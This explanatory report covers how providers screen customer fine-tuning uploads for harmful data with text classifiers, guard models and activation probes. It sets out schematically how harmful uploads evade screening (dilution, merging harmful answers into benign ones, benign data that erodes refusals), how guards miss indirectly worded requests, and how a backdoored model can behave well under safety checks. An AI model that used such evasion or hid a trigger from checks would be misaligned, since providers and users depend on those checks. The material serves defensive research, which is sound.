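# Detecting malicious fine-tuning requests with trained text classifiers

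## What a fine-tuning request is and how its data are screened

A fine-tuning request is a customer's order to a language model provider to train one of its models further on a file of examples that the customer uploads. Businesses use fine-tuning to get a model that answers in their house style, sorts their support tickets or writes in a fixed format. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that the provider trained into the model. When it makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, it is harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer intended that result.

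Providers therefore have reason to check what customers upload. They can use a text classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models, such as Llama Guard, trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Some research on harmful fine-tuning assumes that such checks fail. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody can separate the harmful examples in an upload from the benign ones, and changes the training procedure instead. Experiments can test how far this assumption holds.

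### From uploaded file to custom model

The basic form of the service is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. An example is usually a prompt paired with the response the model should learn. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes ten harmless examples. In one, an instruction describes a factual but sarcastic chatbot, a user asks who discovered Antarctica, and the response names Bellingshausen and Lazarev and adds a jibe about what schools teach. The other nine make the same joke about other facts. The sample file in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* has ten questions about the weather in American cities, each answered with a call to a weather function, so it teaches the model a format rather than a tone.

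Any check on uploaded training files has to work across a wide range of sizes. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples and advise customers to start with fifty good ones. Google Cloud allowed up to ten million text examples for a Gemini model, according to its December 2025 documentation.

Once the file is in, the provider runs the examples through the model and adjusts the model's weights so that its output moves towards the responses in the file. Written out, training looks for weights $w$ that make this average loss small:

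$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the matching response, and $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that response given the prompt. Training often makes several passes, or epochs, over the file; OpenAI's sample job makes ten. The provider also doesn't have to change every weight. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction takes only 65,536. This reduction is a large part of why providers can afford to sell private versions of big models.

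After fine-tuning, OpenAI gives the customer an identifier that begins with "ft:", which the customer uses in API calls in place of the ordinary model's name. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and Liu and colleagues point out that the provider also remains responsible for what the model produces.

### Why a small amount of harmful data matters

Providers finish safety training before customers fine-tune the model. According to *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, the provider usually trains the raw model on instructions, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (training steered by people's judgements of the model's answers), and then opens the model to customers. The provider does not repeat the expensive second step after each customer's job, and implicitly assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

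The loss above rewards the model for matching the responses in the file and has no term for preserving its other behavior. Training on an example in which the model answers a harmful request directly weakens its habit of refusing, and a benign example about invoices does not counteract this because it has nothing to do with refusal. So 950 benign examples do not simply cancel out the effect of 50 harmful ones. This sketch of the mechanism is unproven, but it fits the measurements.

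Researchers first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of commercial models. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the work in a policy brief. The researchers tested two models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, after both adversarial and benign fine-tuning. They concluded that a closed model that customers can fine-tune through an API is much closer in risk to an openly released model than to a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune.

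Later work has confirmed the direction of the effect on newer models. Liu and colleagues built training sets of 1,000 examples with varying shares of harmful ones, used standard fine-tuning on an openly available model, and measured how often it then responded unsafely to unseen malicious instructions. The rate was 15.1 percent after training on a clean set, 21.0 percent with 50 harmful examples, 27.6 percent with 100, and 25.8 percent with 150. The slight drop at 150 is a reason not to treat such figures as exact. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, reports that fine-tuning makes models less safe and safety evaluations less consistent. The researchers began the study because they doubted that safety scores would hold steady across changes as trivial as a different random seed.

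The size of the effect is much less settled. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran representative attacks under one protocol and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Comparing results across papers is even harder. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defence methods and found that more than 60 percent were tested on a combination of datasets that nobody else used.

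### The kinds of upload a provider has to tell apart

Ordinary business data make up the background. Against it a provider is looking for five kinds of upload, which in schematic form look like this:

- openly harmful: 200 requests for help with a crime, each with a willing answer
- diluted: 5,000 customer-service exchanges with 20 of those crime items scattered among them
- merged: a request for a recipe, where the response contains the recipe and, in the same text, an answer to a harmful question
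- refusal-laden: 300 items in which the response declines to help
- harmful only in effect: 100 plain questions with plain, correct answers, after which the trained model refuses fewer harmful requests than before

Diluting an upload with harmless examples makes the file as a whole harder to judge. The harmful examples are unchanged, so a classifier that reads one example at a time can identify them as easily as before. When harmful and harmless text are merged in a single example, that example becomes harder to classify because most of its text may now be about a harmless topic such as cooking.

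Training data full of refusals may be safe or harmful. Refusals of dangerous questions are good safety data, but refusals of harmless ones, such as how to boil an egg, train the model to refuse for no reason. Li and colleagues count this as damage too, and use the term "safety alignment drift" for both too little refusal and too much. A refusal can also hide harmful content elsewhere in the same response. A classifier that has learned to treat refusals as a sign of either safety or danger will get some of these cases wrong.

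An upload can be harmful in effect even when no single example in it is, and reading the examples one by one won't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues report from their experiments that purely benign examples can compromise the safety training of instruction-tuned models. The customer may not know that the upload is harmful. Hossain and colleagues describe motives ranging from accidental contamination to a deliberate attempt to break the service's safeguards, but a text classifier receives the same file whatever the motive.

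### Removing an example and rejecting a job

Screening involves two decisions: whether to remove individual examples and whether to refuse the whole job. A classifier scores examples, so the provider needs a further rule to decide on the job from those scores. It might reject the job if the classifier flags even one example, or only if the number or share of flagged examples passes a threshold.

Screening mistakes are more serious when they affect a whole upload than when they affect a single example. A customer whose benign upload is wrongly rejected loses the project, but one who loses a benign example out of perhaps thousands may never notice. If the provider misses a single harmful example, it may have little effect, whereas a harmful upload can produce a model that answers harmful requests for as long as it stays online.

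In a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Ayala (2025) quotes a notice her organisation received that contains both a finding about examples and a decision about the upload. The finding was a count of 70 for violence, with some line numbers as samples, and the decision was to fail the job. Ayala wrote that removing the flagged items was no use to her because they were essential to the classifier her organisation was building. Her organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models, and she asked whether it could do the same for the training check.

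If her account is right, her text was violent but her purpose was legitimate. The opposite also happens, when training on innocuous text has a harmful result. The provider wants to know what training on the text will do, but a classifier only classifies the text itself.

### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

The standard measures are all calculated from one small table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier checks an upload of 1,000 examples, 50 of which are truly harmful.

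| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly benign | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 40 of 59, or about 68 percent.

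Unlike the other two, precision depends on how much of the upload is harmful. If the same classifier screens an upload with only 5 harmful examples in 1,000, it will catch about 4 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 17 percent even though the classifier is no worse. At that false alarm rate, a provider that rejected every upload with at least one flag would turn away almost every clean file of this size.

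The classifier gives each example a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which an example is flagged as harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false-positive rate or at best leaves it unchanged, so recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. All of these measures apply to whole uploads as well as to individual examples, and a classifier can do well at one level and poorly at the other.

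An in-distribution test evaluates a classifier on held-out examples from the same sources as its training data. An out-of-distribution test uses sources or attack styles that were absent from the training data. This is closer to what a provider faces, because new customers submit files from sources the classifier wasn't trained on.

### What the providers say about screening

Microsoft gives the clearest public account of a check before training. As of November 2025, its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* states that Microsoft evaluates the data of customers who fine-tune GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer is told which categories were detected and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and their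 custom content filters do not affect the evaluation. Microsoft invites customers to fix the file and resubmit it, but does not describe removing the flagged lines itself and training on the rest.

OpenAI is less open about this stage. The safety section of its *Supervised fine-tuning* covers the finished model and does not describe any check of the training file. Judging by the rejections customers receive, however, OpenAI does check the file. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a rejection saying that the moderation system had blocked the file because it contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or because it attempted to create outputs that violate them. The first reason concerns the number of bad examples, and the second concerns the purpose of the file as a whole.

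The customer who posted the message said that the content was clean, that the same file had been accepted for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in it even with the threshold at 0.001. OpenAI may screen uploads with a different and stricter classifier, or it may judge the file as a whole. The customer may also have made the file sound more harmless than it was. An outsider cannot tell, and one forum post is weak evidence for anything beyond the existence of the check and the wording of the notice.

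Both companies also test the model after training. OpenAI assesses its behaviour in 13 categories, including illicit advice, propaganda and instructions for self-harm, and sets a pass threshold for each. If too many test items in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and checks them for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the data. These tests can catch a harmful upload in which every example looks innocent, which reading the examples could not do. However, Hossain and colleagues note that an attacker can train in a backdoor, so that the model behaves well under casual safety checks and produces unsafe output only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. This is one argument for screening the data as well.

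In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a recall or false-positive rate for its screening, so any figures have to come from researchers' experiments with other classifiers.

Less information is available about the other two large providers, Google and Amazon. Google Cloud's December 2025 page on tuning Gemini covers use cases, size limits and evaluation, but not harmful training data. Google may still screen for such data without describing the check on that page. It is also unclear whether Amazon screens for it.

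### Who can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July so did those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will shut down the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the 2023 experiments, on 23 October 2026.

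Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models elsewhere. In May 2026 Microsoft's Foundry platform listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, along with openly released models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 was available for reinforcement fine-tuning in a private preview. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised current customers that they could keep training those two older models.

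Google is still adding to its fine-tuning options. In June 2026, Google Cloud listed supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on its agent platform, and Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows developers how to run a job on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence for Amazon is second-hand. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote in a blog post on OpenAI's withdrawal that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

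## Training experiments: how a classifier is built and what its data teach it

Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment on upload screening, which would train text classifiers on different sets of fine-tuning uploads and compare the results. Researchers have done similar work on chat prompts, question-answer pairs and web documents used for pretraining. They build their classifiers in much the same way, and their findings about data and labels probably apply to uploads better than their scores do.

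### Collecting the examples

Training a classifier requires harmful and benign examples, which researchers usually take from public collections. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues took 6,000 prompts from four such collections. AdvBench supplied openly harmful instructions, and Chatbot Arena supplied ordinary user requests. The other two contained both benign prompts and prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. Seven open models each answered every prompt, producing 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs.

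*WildGuard* (2024) trains its guard model on 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. The harmful and benign prompts both include plain and adversarial requests, and the responses include refusals and compliant answers.

This variety matters because a classifier will use any feature that separates the two sets. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), all 13,000 harmful training prompts came from one dataset and all 13,000 benign ones from another, so a classifier could do well in training just by telling the datasets apart.

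Researchers also have to set some data aside before training. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) drew on 18 datasets, reserving a fifth of the examples for testing and a fifth of the remainder for choosing settings. It kept nine more datasets out of training as an out-of-distribution test.

### Labelling the prompt and response together

Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the response, so whether an example is harmful depends on how the response handles the prompt. If someone asks how to pick pockets and the response gives tips, the example is harmful. If the response is a refusal, the same question makes a good safety example. A classifier trained on examples labeled by their prompts alone would flag both, and a provider that relied on it would remove the safety examples a careful customer had included.

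Mishra and colleagues compared the labels on prompts with the labels on models' responses. The source collection labeled 53 percent of their prompts malicious, but only 3.66 percent of the prompt-response pairs contained a harmful response. The two labels matched in 50.46 percent of pairs, which is barely better than chance given the base rates (Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Whether a prompt led to a harmful response also depended on the model. At least one of the seven models responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

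The 50 percent figure doesn't apply directly to uploads. Part of the gap comes from the source collections, in two of which "malicious" meant a prompt injection rather than a request for something harmful. The responses also came from safety-trained models, which mostly refused. An attacker who writes a training file will include answers that comply, so the prompt and response labels will agree much more often in a harmful upload. The two labels differ mainly in files from customers who include refusals on purpose.

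Even with the right rule, people disagree about where harm begins, and a classifier learns the boundary of whichever labeller the researcher chooses. Two annotators labelled the same 1,050 pairs and agreed on 92.57 percent of them, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Mishra and colleagues used a language model to label the full set, after checking that its labels matched each annotator's at least as often as the two annotators' labels matched each other.

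### Choosing what the classifier reads

The classifier can read the prompt alone or the prompt with the response. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompt-response pairs and tested each with and without the response. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.036 for random guessing on their data. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.885 with the response and 0.052 without it. The other four scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the response and between 0.38 and 0.51 without it, so the prompt alone carries some information. A classifier trained only on prompts might have done better in the prompt-only test.

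At its chosen threshold, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 87.6 percent and a precision of 74.9 percent. The test set had 6,998 pairs, of which 3.56 percent were harmful. These figures imply roughly 73 false alarms among the 6,749 benign pairs, a false-positive rate of about 1.1 percent.

Chat services have a reason to classify a response before it is complete, since they pay to generate every word of a response they may then block. The classifiers reached most of their full performance after reading the first 30 percent of a response. A provider that screens an upload already has the complete response, so it gains little by reading only part of it.

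### Choosing a model

The simplest text classifier counts words and applies logistic regression. Each word $k$ in the vocabulary has a weight $v_k$, and the score of a text in which the word appears $c_k$ times is

$$s = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k v_k c_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Such a classifier is very cheap, and anyone can inspect its weights. It ignores word order, so "kill" adds the same amount to the score in a threat as in a question about stopping a computer program.

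A small encoder, such as BERT or its relative DeBERTa, represents each word using the words around it and then computes a score from these representations. Encoders have tens or hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers; Prompt-Guard-2, one of the five that Mishra and colleagues tested, has 86 million. Guard models are larger, and Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. It outputs its verdict as a word, so researchers use the probability of the word "unsafe" as its score. A linear probe applies logistic regression to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe adds very little computation if the model is already processing the text for another purpose.

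Model size did not determine the ranking in Mishra and colleagues' test. After fine-tuning, WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.685, and the smaller DeBERTa encoder scored 0.683. Training on the right labels had a larger effect for some models, such as Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.252 as released and 0.885 after fine-tuning on the new pairs.

### Training and setting the threshold

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to make its scores match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy. For $m$ examples with labels $z_j$ (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) and scores $s_j$, it is

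$$J = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[z_j \log s_j + (1-z_j)\log(1-s_j)\Big]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. A harmful example with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

Imbalanced data make these classifiers harder to train. When 3.6 percent of examples are harmful, a classifier that labels everything benign is right 96.4 percent of the time, and most of the loss comes from benign text. Mishra and colleagues compared six remedies, including giving harmful examples more weight in the loss and repeating them until they made up 20 percent of the training data. Weighting worked best for Llama Guard 3, repetition for WildGuard, and the ordinary loss for DeBERTa.

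The last step is to set the threshold. A common procedure is to run the finished classifier on benign text that it did not train on and pick the score that only 1 percent of the texts exceed. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so each threshold flagged exactly 100 of them. The pool of benign text has to be large because the sampling error on a 1 percent rate is almost half a percentage point with 500 items, compared with about a tenth of a point with 10,000.

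The pool also has to resemble the text that the classifier will screen. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 percent of prompts when Karne applied them to another chat collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Customers' training files differ from chat prompts far more than two chat collections differ from each other, so a provider would need to set its threshold on benign uploads, ideally from many industries.

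Mishra and colleagues instead chose the thresholds that maximised F1 on validation data. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on how common harmful examples are, which a provider doesn't know for any given upload.

### A classifier trained on BeaverTails

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) built an early classifier for harmful question-answer pairs while testing a way to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, described in *Representation Noising*. They needed it to measure how harmful the model's answers became after an attack. They trained a very small DeBERTa encoder on about 330,000 pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, which crowdworkers had labeled safe or unsafe. It reached an F1 of 0.87, a score that can result from precision and recall of 87 percent each, or from 95 percent precision and 80 percent recall.

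Rosati and colleagues did not rely on general moderation tools, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google Jigsaw's Perspective, for two reasons. These tools may flag a harmful question even when the answer is a refusal. They were also designed to detect toxic language, and instructions for a crime can be polite.

A comparison on answers to 300 harmful questions supports the second reason. After Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 harmful examples, the average score from their classifier rose from 0.05 to 0.73. The average from Perspective rose only from 0.09 to 0.18, and the average from OpenAI's tool from 0.00 to 0.01. The score from a language model acting as judge rose from 1.23 to 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, in line with the new classifier. The new classifier had an advantage because it was trained on BeaverTails, the source of the questions, but the judge had no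 such advantage. Both moderation tools may have improved since 2024.

This result weakens the argument of the OpenAI customer who said a blocked file was clean because the public moderation model flagged nothing in it. A low score from such a tool is weak evidence that question-answer data are harmless, although a threshold as low as the customer's 0.001 might have caught some of the answers in this test.

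### Filtering pretraining data

Companies that train models have also used classifiers on their own training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the documents on which a model first learns. The researchers compared six classification methods. In one that required a lot of compute, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of forbidden content and asked it to flag documents that matched. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled documents. In another method, they trained a copy of a model on harmful documents and flagged any text that the copy predicted much better than the original did. FastText, which resembles the word-count classifier but also uses pairs of adjacent words, needed orders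 of magnitude less compute than the small model. Matching documents against a list of suspicious names needed the least.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model was second with 0.94. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they ran this test on synthetic ones. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents as answers to ordinary science questions and the harmful ones as answers to questions about weapons.

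The classifiers ranked differently on real pretraining documents than on synthetic ones. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every document was too expensive, so Chen and colleagues had it check only those that the small model flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on questions about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. Filtering with the small model alone did lower accuracy on those questions, at one threshold from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, with no significant loss on other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than a written description does.

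A difference of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text was therefore weak evidence of which filter would work better in practice. Testing an upload classifier on invented attack files has the same problem, because real customers' files will look different.

### Cheap monitors trained on synthetic prompts

Anthropic has also studied how to reduce the computation needed to monitor a model in use with a classifier. Using a separate model as the classifier adds a lot of computation. For example, running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost by about a quarter. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid most of this added computation by reusing what the main model already computes.

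Every monitor was trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. The monitors trained for comparison were separate models that needed 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 percent as much compute to run as the model they monitored. The score was the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, plotted on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 percent so that performance at low false-positive rates counted heavily.

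| Monitor | Added cost, percent of the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1 (illustrative) | below the 0.6 percent model |
| Probe with a moving average of scores | 0.1 (illustrative) | between the 2 and 9 percent models |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | between the 2 and 9 percent models |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25 (illustrative) | about level with the 25 percent model |

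Cunningham and colleagues marked three of the costs as illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

The two cheapest probes do the same training and differ only in how they combine evidence across a text, yet one did far better. Suppose a probe gives a token (a word or piece of a word) a raw value of +3 if it looks dangerous and −3 if it does not, and that 10 tokens in a text of 1,000 look dangerous. The average is −2.94, which $\sigma$ turns into a score of 0.050. A text with no dangerous tokens gets 0.047, so the two are almost indistinguishable. The better probe scores each token separately and updates a running value,

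$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}$$

and then takes the highest value that $E_t$ reaches. After four dangerous tokens in a row it stands at about 0.90, however long the rest of the text may be.

Cunningham and colleagues also chained monitors together, so that one needing little compute cleared most prompts and the one needing the most checked the rest. If the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1 percent of the guarded model's compute, and it sends 5 percent of harmless prompts on to a second stage as large as the guarded model, the total is $0.1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.1$ percent of the guarded model's compute. In their tests, arrangements like this cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

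They warn that nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly. Human attackers wrote some of the test prompts, but they were trying to beat a different system. The monitors also take only prompts as input.

### What changes when the object is an upload

The computation a classifier needs matters less when screening uploads than when screening live chat. A training step takes two to three times as much computation as reading the same text, and OpenAI's sample job goes through its file ten times. One screening pass by a classifier as large as the model being trained would add roughly 3 to 5 percent to the computation for such a job. A provider can therefore screen uploads with one or more large guard models, where a chat service would have to use a probe.

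False alarms matter more in screening fine-tuning data than in filtering pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) filtered pretraining data for biology that might help someone make a weapon, and chose to remove too much rather than too little. The first stage, which needed little compute, flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. In a milder version, an encoder trained on 198,184 labelled documents reviewed those flagged in the last phase of training and restored some of them. The strong version removed every flagged document, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Its models showed no apparent loss of general ability, because other text could replace what was removed. A customer who loses 8 percent of a carefully written fine-tuning file has no other text to replace it, and may lose the very examples the model was meant to learn from.

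The writer of the text may also be trying to evade the classifier. A customer can edit a rejected file and try again, whereas web documents don't change in response to a filter.

Some researchers have built filters for fine-tuning data, but they did not compare text classifiers trained on different sets of uploads. The filter closest to such a classifier is described in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They trained a "teacher" model on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts. To find a direction in the model's internal space that represents refusal, they subtracted the teacher's average activation for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones at one layer. An extra term in the teacher's training loss pushes harmful prompts towards this direction and harmless ones away from it. The system then measures how closely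 each prompt in a customer's file aligns with the direction and excludes any example above a threshold from training.

This filter reads only prompts. It doesn't need to read the responses in Ham and colleagues' experiments, because every harmful prompt in the customer's data comes with a harmful response. If a file paired harmful questions with good refusals, the filter would discard the refusals along with the questions.

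Other systems move further from text classification. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks examples by how closely their activations resemble those of safe and unsafe reference sets. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a classifier on activations to estimate harmful intent during fine-tuning. The training procedure then keeps riskier updates close to a safe reference model, which removes the need to reject the training file.

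### Retraining a guard on different mixtures of data

Karne's study provides the most detailed evidence on how each part of the training data affects a classifier, although it concerns chat requests rather than fine-tuning requests. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same intent. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the intent was preserved in 97 percent of them, and the other in 100 percent.

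Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording and 12 in blunt wording. Guard models missed many of the requests that Gemma answered. At thresholds that flagged 1 percent of benign chat prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 94 percent of the blunt requests and 15 percent of the indirect ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 99 percent of the blunt requests and 40 percent of the indirect ones. The guards apparently relied on blunt wording as a sign of harm.

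An intervention inside Qwen3Guard supports that interpretation. Karne computed the average difference between the guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of the same requests, then added it to the activations while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share it flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent, although the text was unchanged. A difference computed from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96 percent.

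Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on several mixtures, using 450 of the harmful requests for training and the other 197 for testing. Karne repeated rows where necessary to give each mixture equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows, and reset the threshold each time so that the classifier flagged 1 percent of the same benign pool. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. The first results column gives recall on the 105 held-out requests that Gemma answered in indirect wording. The next two give false-positive rates, first on harmless requests in indirect wording and then on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words. The last two give recall on harmful requests from outside benchmarks, first on those with persuasive framing and then averaged over all 24 test sets.

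| Training data | Held-out recall | False positives, indirect | False positives, XSTest | Recall, persuasive | Recall, all outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard as released) | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests as written, ordinary prompts | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 46.1 |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 3.5 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 33.4 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 64.0 |
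| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 55.3 |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91.4 | about 2 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 44.1 |
| Both in three wordings, plus safe requests with harm words and a penalty | 87.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 23.4 | 52.4 |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly closed the recall gap on the held-out requests. But every request that Karne had reworded to be indirect was labeled unsafe, so the guard learned to associate indirect wording with harm and began to flag 16.1 percent of harmless requests in that style. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data lowered that rate to 1.1 percent and kept most of the gain in recall.

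Training on harmful requests as written caused a separate problem with XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. The guard as released flagged 0.4 percent of these prompts, and after this training it flagged 13.7 percent. Words like "kill" are common in harmful requests but rare in the ordinary chat prompts used as safe examples, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as evidence of harm.

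Karne tried to reduce false positives by adding 1,350 hard negatives, which are safe prompts that look harmful, from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. With three wordings on both the harmful and safe sides, this lowered XSTest false positives by only about a point and cut recall on persuasive requests from 36.1 to 3.5 percent. Karne argues that OR-Bench prompts and persuasive attacks both read as indirect requests near a harmful topic, so labelling all the OR-Bench prompts safe trains the guard to treat that whole style as safe. The damage was worst, with held-out recall falling to 3.5 percent, when the harmful side had no indirect requests to offset them.

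The last mixture deals with alarming words more carefully. Karne collected 450 safe requests that contain such words and put each into the same three wordings, so that the words appeared under the safe label at every level of bluntness. Karne also added a penalty to the loss for harmless rows. If $s_{jk}$ is the probability that the retrained guard gives to verdict $k$ on row $j$, and $t_{jk}$ is the probability that the released guard gave, the loss for the row is

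$$\ell_j = -\log s_{j,z_j} + \lambda\, h_j \sum_k s_{jk}\log\frac{s_{jk}}{t_{jk}}$$

where $z_j$ is the correct verdict, $h_j$ is 1 for harmless rows and 0 for harmful ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they drift apart. The released guard already handled harmless text with alarming words well, so holding the new guard close to it on such text preserves that skill.

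Together the two changes cut the false positive rate on XSTest from 9.4 to 4.8 percent. With the new safe requests but no penalty, the rate was 6.8 percent, so each change accounted for roughly half of the reduction. More than tripling the number of safe requests with alarming words lowered that rate only to 6.7 percent. On a set of 250 prompts, the whole improvement amounts to about 12 fewer false positives, and the confidence intervals before and after the changes overlap slightly.

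But recall on persuasively worded harmful requests fell from 36.1 to 23.4 percent. Karne does not isolate the cause, but both the new safe requests and the penalty may have contributed. Some of the new safe requests are indirect and touch on alarming subjects, so they attach the safe label to some of the style of persuasive attacks, as OR-Bench does to a much greater degree. The penalty keeps the guard's output on harmless text close to that of a version that caught only 8.1 percent of persuasive requests, which may also lower the scores of text that resembles the harmless examples. The loss is better established than the gain because it was measured on about 2,200 persuasive requests.

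The trade-off may differ between guards. When Karne repeated the experiment on Llama Guard 3, the safe requests and the penalty cut false positives on XSTest from 29.6 to 13.3 percent, and average recall on the outside benchmarks rose from 44.0 to 47.5 percent.

The training data also needed ordinary harmless text. In one run, Karne left it out, so the only harmless examples were safe requests with alarming words. The false positive rate on XSTest fell to 0.3 percent, but the guard now scored 7 to 11 percent of everyday chat prompts close to 1. Limiting false positives on those prompts to 1 percent required raising the threshold to 0.9995, which cut held-out recall to 40 percent.

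Karne concludes that any writing style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut for the classifier, and that the remedy is to include every style under both labels. The evidence comes from single English requests without responses, and nobody has tested this on uploads. If it holds there, a provider would need harmful and benign examples of each kind of file it receives, such as support chats, medical notes, code and refusals. If violent language appeared only in a screener's harmful examples, the screener would misclassify uploads like Ayala's rejected file, which contained violent text for training a classifier.

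## Calculation: what dilution does to the verdict on a whole upload

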